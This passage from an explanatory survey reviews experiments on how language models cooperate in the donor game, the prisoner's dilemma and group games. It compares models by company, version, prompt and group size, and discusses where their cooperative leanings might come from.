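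Five runs per condition would not be enough. If 60% of runs succeed in one condition and 20% in another, the observed difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about 28 points with five runs each and about 14 with 20. Neutral chains without scores are a good starting point because they take the least computation, as agents don't have to play the game. An ordinary run needs 1,440 donation decisions, but a neutral one needs only its 66 strategies and a measure of their generosity. For models that state their opening gifts as percentages, reading those figures from the text would give a first answer.

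## What the runs reveal about the models' dispositions

The same base model can produce populations that end up very different, so a generous population does not show that its base model is generous. In Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets, agents on the same model became highly accurate in one and highly inaccurate in the other. Selection could also push two-norm learners with the same prior to opposite extremes.

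Chance at the start of a run can also matter. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all the final prompts descended from just one of the 20 original prompts. The end point of such a run shows which original prompt won out, but little about the range of prompts the model tends to write.

### What a lineage's end point combines

A run of the donor game combines four things that experimenters could measure separately:

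| What to measure | In the donor game | Nearest counterpart in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation strategy | The strategy a model writes before it has read any advice | A draw from the prior |
| Revision | How a newcomer changes the survivors' advice | A draw from the posterior |
| Play | How much an agent with a given strategy gives to a given opponent | The likelihood |
| Outcome | How generous and how rich the population ends up | The end point of a chain with selection |

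First-generation strategies are the most direct evidence of a model's prior. Revisions are indirect evidence, because a neutral chain of revisions reveals a prior only if newcomers sample from a posterior. GPT-4o mini apparently didn't do this with coin flips.

How much an agent gives depends on its opponent, so its gifts can change while its strategy stays the same. The outcome of a run also depends on payoffs, pairings and luck, so it describes the population rather than an individual learner.

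Even a prior depends on the prompt as well as the model. The same model might have made different opening gifts without the warning that only the better half of the agents would survive.

Repeating the donor game with newer models would show whether the 2024 differences have lasted. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no such repeat on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from other games, most of which don't include inherited advice.

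### Play without inheritance

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games from experimental economics. In each round, the model reads the rules, the moves so far and the total number of rounds, then chooses a move. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for the options, so a model can't choose one just because it is labelled "cooperate".

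In ten of the games, a player's own gain conflicts with the group's. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where, as in the donation game, each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation across the ten ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by making matching choices, the models' scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso concludes that the models are similarly competent but differ in how willing they are to cooperate.

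However, the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played one another as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. The nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs. A fairer comparison looks at what each model did after its opponent cooperated or defected:

| Model | Cooperation after opponent cooperated | Cooperation after opponent defected | How often opponents had just cooperated | Overall cooperation |
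|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% | 1.5% |

Affonso interprets the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more. But if Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to them as before, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, closing nearly half of the gap. GPT-5 Nano would still have cooperated only about 2% of the time.

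This adjustment may overcorrect, since a model partly causes its opponents' behaviour. For example, tit-for-tat defects against a model that defects. The overall rate therefore reflects both how a model plays and the results of its play, even though each game has only a few players and no inheritance.

Two models with similar overall cooperation rates can also follow different policies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in the ninth of ten rounds but never in the last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. GPT-4o Mini's overall rate is only six points below Gemini's, but it was much more forgiving after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but grants that they may just not reason backward from the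 last round. Agents in the donor game didn't know when it would end, so that game could not have revealed this kind of last-round difference.

### Companies and versions

Among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the company that made a model accounts for only about 36% of the variation in reported cooperation rates, though Affonso calls it the dominant predictor. Most of that 36% comes from Anthropic, whose four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. Among the Google and OpenAI models alone, company accounts for about 2% of the variation.

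Differences between model versions are often larger:

| Product line | Cooperation in successive versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% |
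| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |

Affonso reports that cooperation at OpenAI fell from 50.3% in a Mini model to 1.5% in a smaller Nano model. Cooperation also fell within both the Mini and Nano lines, but the full-size models show no steady trend. Similarly, the rise at Google holds for Flash models but not for Pro models. The estimates for the full-size and Pro models are less precise because each model played each program only once per game.

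By Affonso's figures, a business that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50% to 94%. That is less than double, though Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often. The rise would still be a large change for anyone who expected the new version to behave like the old one.

### Strategies written to order

A model's round-by-round choices may not reveal what strategy it would write, and the written strategy is what mattered in the donor game. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts called for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and each model then turned its own strategies into code.

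Each population began with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to spread, and a run continued until one attitude had taken over. Agents copied attitudes exactly and no strategy was rewritten, so the experiment had selection without transmission bias. If payoffs had no effect, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs.

With GPT-5.4 Mini, the cooperative attitude took over in 53% of 500 runs when the prompt described the game directly. The figure was 45% when the prompt disguised the game as an everyday situation, such as a trade negotiation, and 70% when the model first criticised and revised its own strategies. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake, that 70% fell to 42%.

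These figures are hard to interpret because cooperative and neutral strategies often behave alike. In a second study, *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies. Under the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max's cooperative and neutral strategies always cooperated with each other and earned practically the same. The neutral attitude took over in 53% of runs and the cooperative one in 46%, but this was essentially genetic drift. How often the aggressive attitude took over is more informative:

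| Model | Direct prompt | Everyday situation | Self-revised | Direct prompt, with mistakes in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
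| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% | 44% |

Under the direct prompt, the models' shares of aggressive takeovers differ by at most 13 percentage points. Changing the prompt moves Gemini 2.5 Flash's share by 22 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 21. Adding mistakes to play moves Qwen3-Max from the lowest share to the highest.

Translating the strategies into code adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.4 Mini translated the strategies of all four Chinese models, so differences among these models can't come from their coding skills. When DeepSeek V4 retranslated about a tenth of the strategies, the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most four percentage points. But the cooperative attitude came first in nine of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from six. Zúñiga Bolívar rightly declines to conclude from the original result that Chinese models are less cooperative than Western ones.

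Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's disposition to cooperate is set by the company that made it. The study tested only one model per company, so it cannot separate the company's effect from the individual model's, and Affonso's results suggest that two models from one company can differ a great deal. The 500 runs in each condition also drew on the same 75 strategies, so the significance tests don't show how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set.

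A population may also end up cooperative because its model writes harsh aggressive strategies. Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones only 2.5% of the time. Cooperative strategies stopped cooperating in return, and the aggressive ones earned less than half as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones 63% of the time, and they took over more often. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of which attitude a model would choose for itself.

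An earlier benchmark with the same design included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o. Under the direct prompt, the cooperative attitude took over in 49% of Claude runs and 53% of ChatGPT-4o runs, a much smaller difference than the one between Claude and GPT-4o in the donor game. The two results are compatible because the benchmark told the models how cooperative to be, whereas in the donor game they chose for themselves, and their sample strategies already differed in the first generation.

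### Instructions, games and group size

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, compared the effect of an instruction with the effect of the model that follows it. They had three models write strategies for three group games, with instructions to be either collective or selfish. They used four synonyms for each attitude to avoid relying on a single word. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each combination of game and attitude, and turned them into code.

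In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everybody benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players choose between light and heavy harvesting of a stock that regrows.

A program then tested each strategy on every sequence of opponents' moves that could arise in a four-player game of seven rounds, 5,461 situations in all. This measures play without letting opponents respond:

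| Game | Instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collective | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Public goods | Selfish | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| Collective risk | Collective | 79% | 70% | 91% |
| Collective risk | Selfish | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| Common resource | Collective | 51% | 33% | 67% |
| Common resource | Selfish | 28% | 12% | 15% |

Changing the instruction from selfish to collective raised cooperation by 21 to 67 percentage points. Among models given the same instruction, the most and least cooperative differed by 5 to 34 points. Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative in all three games, so it seems to interpret "collective" more cautiously than the other models do. Under the selfish instruction, however, no model was the most cooperative in more than one game.

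Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. A user who switched received a random strategy from the existing set, so the strategies themselves never changed. In the common resource game, 56% of users had the collective attitude when they played in groups of four, but only 19% did in groups of 64. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, the population's payoff was 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64.

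Group size alone therefore turned a good outcome into a bad one. In groups of 64, users who chose GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish attitude made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Yet when instructed to be collective, the same model had written the most cooperative strategies for the collective risk game. It was also the most cooperative of the first four models Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

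Neither group size closely resembles the donor game. In these games, players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot identify free riders and withhold help from them.

### How models judge donors

In the donor game, agents need to tell free riding from justified refusal. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models make this distinction. The models read 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping, or refusing to help, someone with a good or bad reputation, and judged whether the potential helper was good or bad.

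All but one of the models generally rated helping a good person as good and refusing as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but they differed on refusing to help one. Some rated this refusal as bad, as image scoring does, and others as acceptable, as Sugden's rule of standing does. In most product lines, the ratings of newer and larger models were closer to accepting it. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to stern judging, a stricter norm under which it is bad to help a bad person.

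GPT-4o's judgments were close to the rule of standing, except that it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good person. When Pires and colleagues simulated populations that used GPT-4o's judgments, this leniency kept cooperation low. The leniency is consistent with the donor game results, where GPT-4o's sample strategies did little to penalise stinginess.

But a model may not play the way its judgments suggest. A player who followed stern judging would refuse to cooperate with defectors, yet in Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. The games and prompts were different, so the model's judgments and its play may be unrelated.

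Judgments also shifted with the type of help at stake, the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and added instructions. When Pires and colleagues told some of the models to maximize cooperation, these models moved toward image scoring. In simulations where everyone shared the same view of each person's reputation, image scoring did only moderately well and stern judging did best. Llama 3.3 70B's judgments sustained cooperation in those simulations, but cooperation fell to nearly zero when individuals formed their own opinions.

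### Where a disposition might come from

Some leanings are stable enough across model versions to need an explanation, though the stability depends on the prompt. In Affonso's study, the cooperation rates of Anthropic's four larger models, which span two versions and two sizes, lie within 2.5 points of one another. Under the direct prompt, Zúñiga Bolívar's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are almost identical to the earlier benchmark's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the models revised their own strategies, the cooperative attitude took over in 39% of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for 3.5 Sonnet.

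Affonso suggests that models are similarly competent because they learn from similar text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Differences in cooperation would then come from post-training, when each company teaches its models how to respond to people. This is plausible because companies differ more in their post-training methods than in the text they use. But Affonso acknowledges that the data don't show the cause. Models from different companies also differ in size, data and design.

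In Affonso's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time when it answered directly and 39.3% when it could reason at length first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5% and 26.5%. Low cooperation in these models is therefore unlikely to come from answering without reasoning at length first.

The other comparison is between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which share a pretrained model but had different post-training. Their overall cooperation rates were similar, at 31.0% and 36.6%, but R1 cooperated after 22.8% of its opponents' defections and V3 after only 8.8%. This suggests that post-training can change how a model responds to defection, but it is only one pair, and R1 also reasons at length before it answers.

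Research outside these games also suggests that post-training shapes models' dispositions. Affonso cites work by Cheung and colleagues in which training on human feedback strengthened biases in models' moral decisions, and Perez and colleagues found that instruction training moved the attractors of their text chains. But none of these studies of cooperation compares a model before and after post-training. Researchers could make that comparison with open models whose developers release both versions, by giving each version the donor game's first prompt and then its revision prompt. A difference in opening gifts would show that post-training changed the prior for the first prompt. A difference in how the two versions rewrote the same advice would show that it changed the transmission bias.
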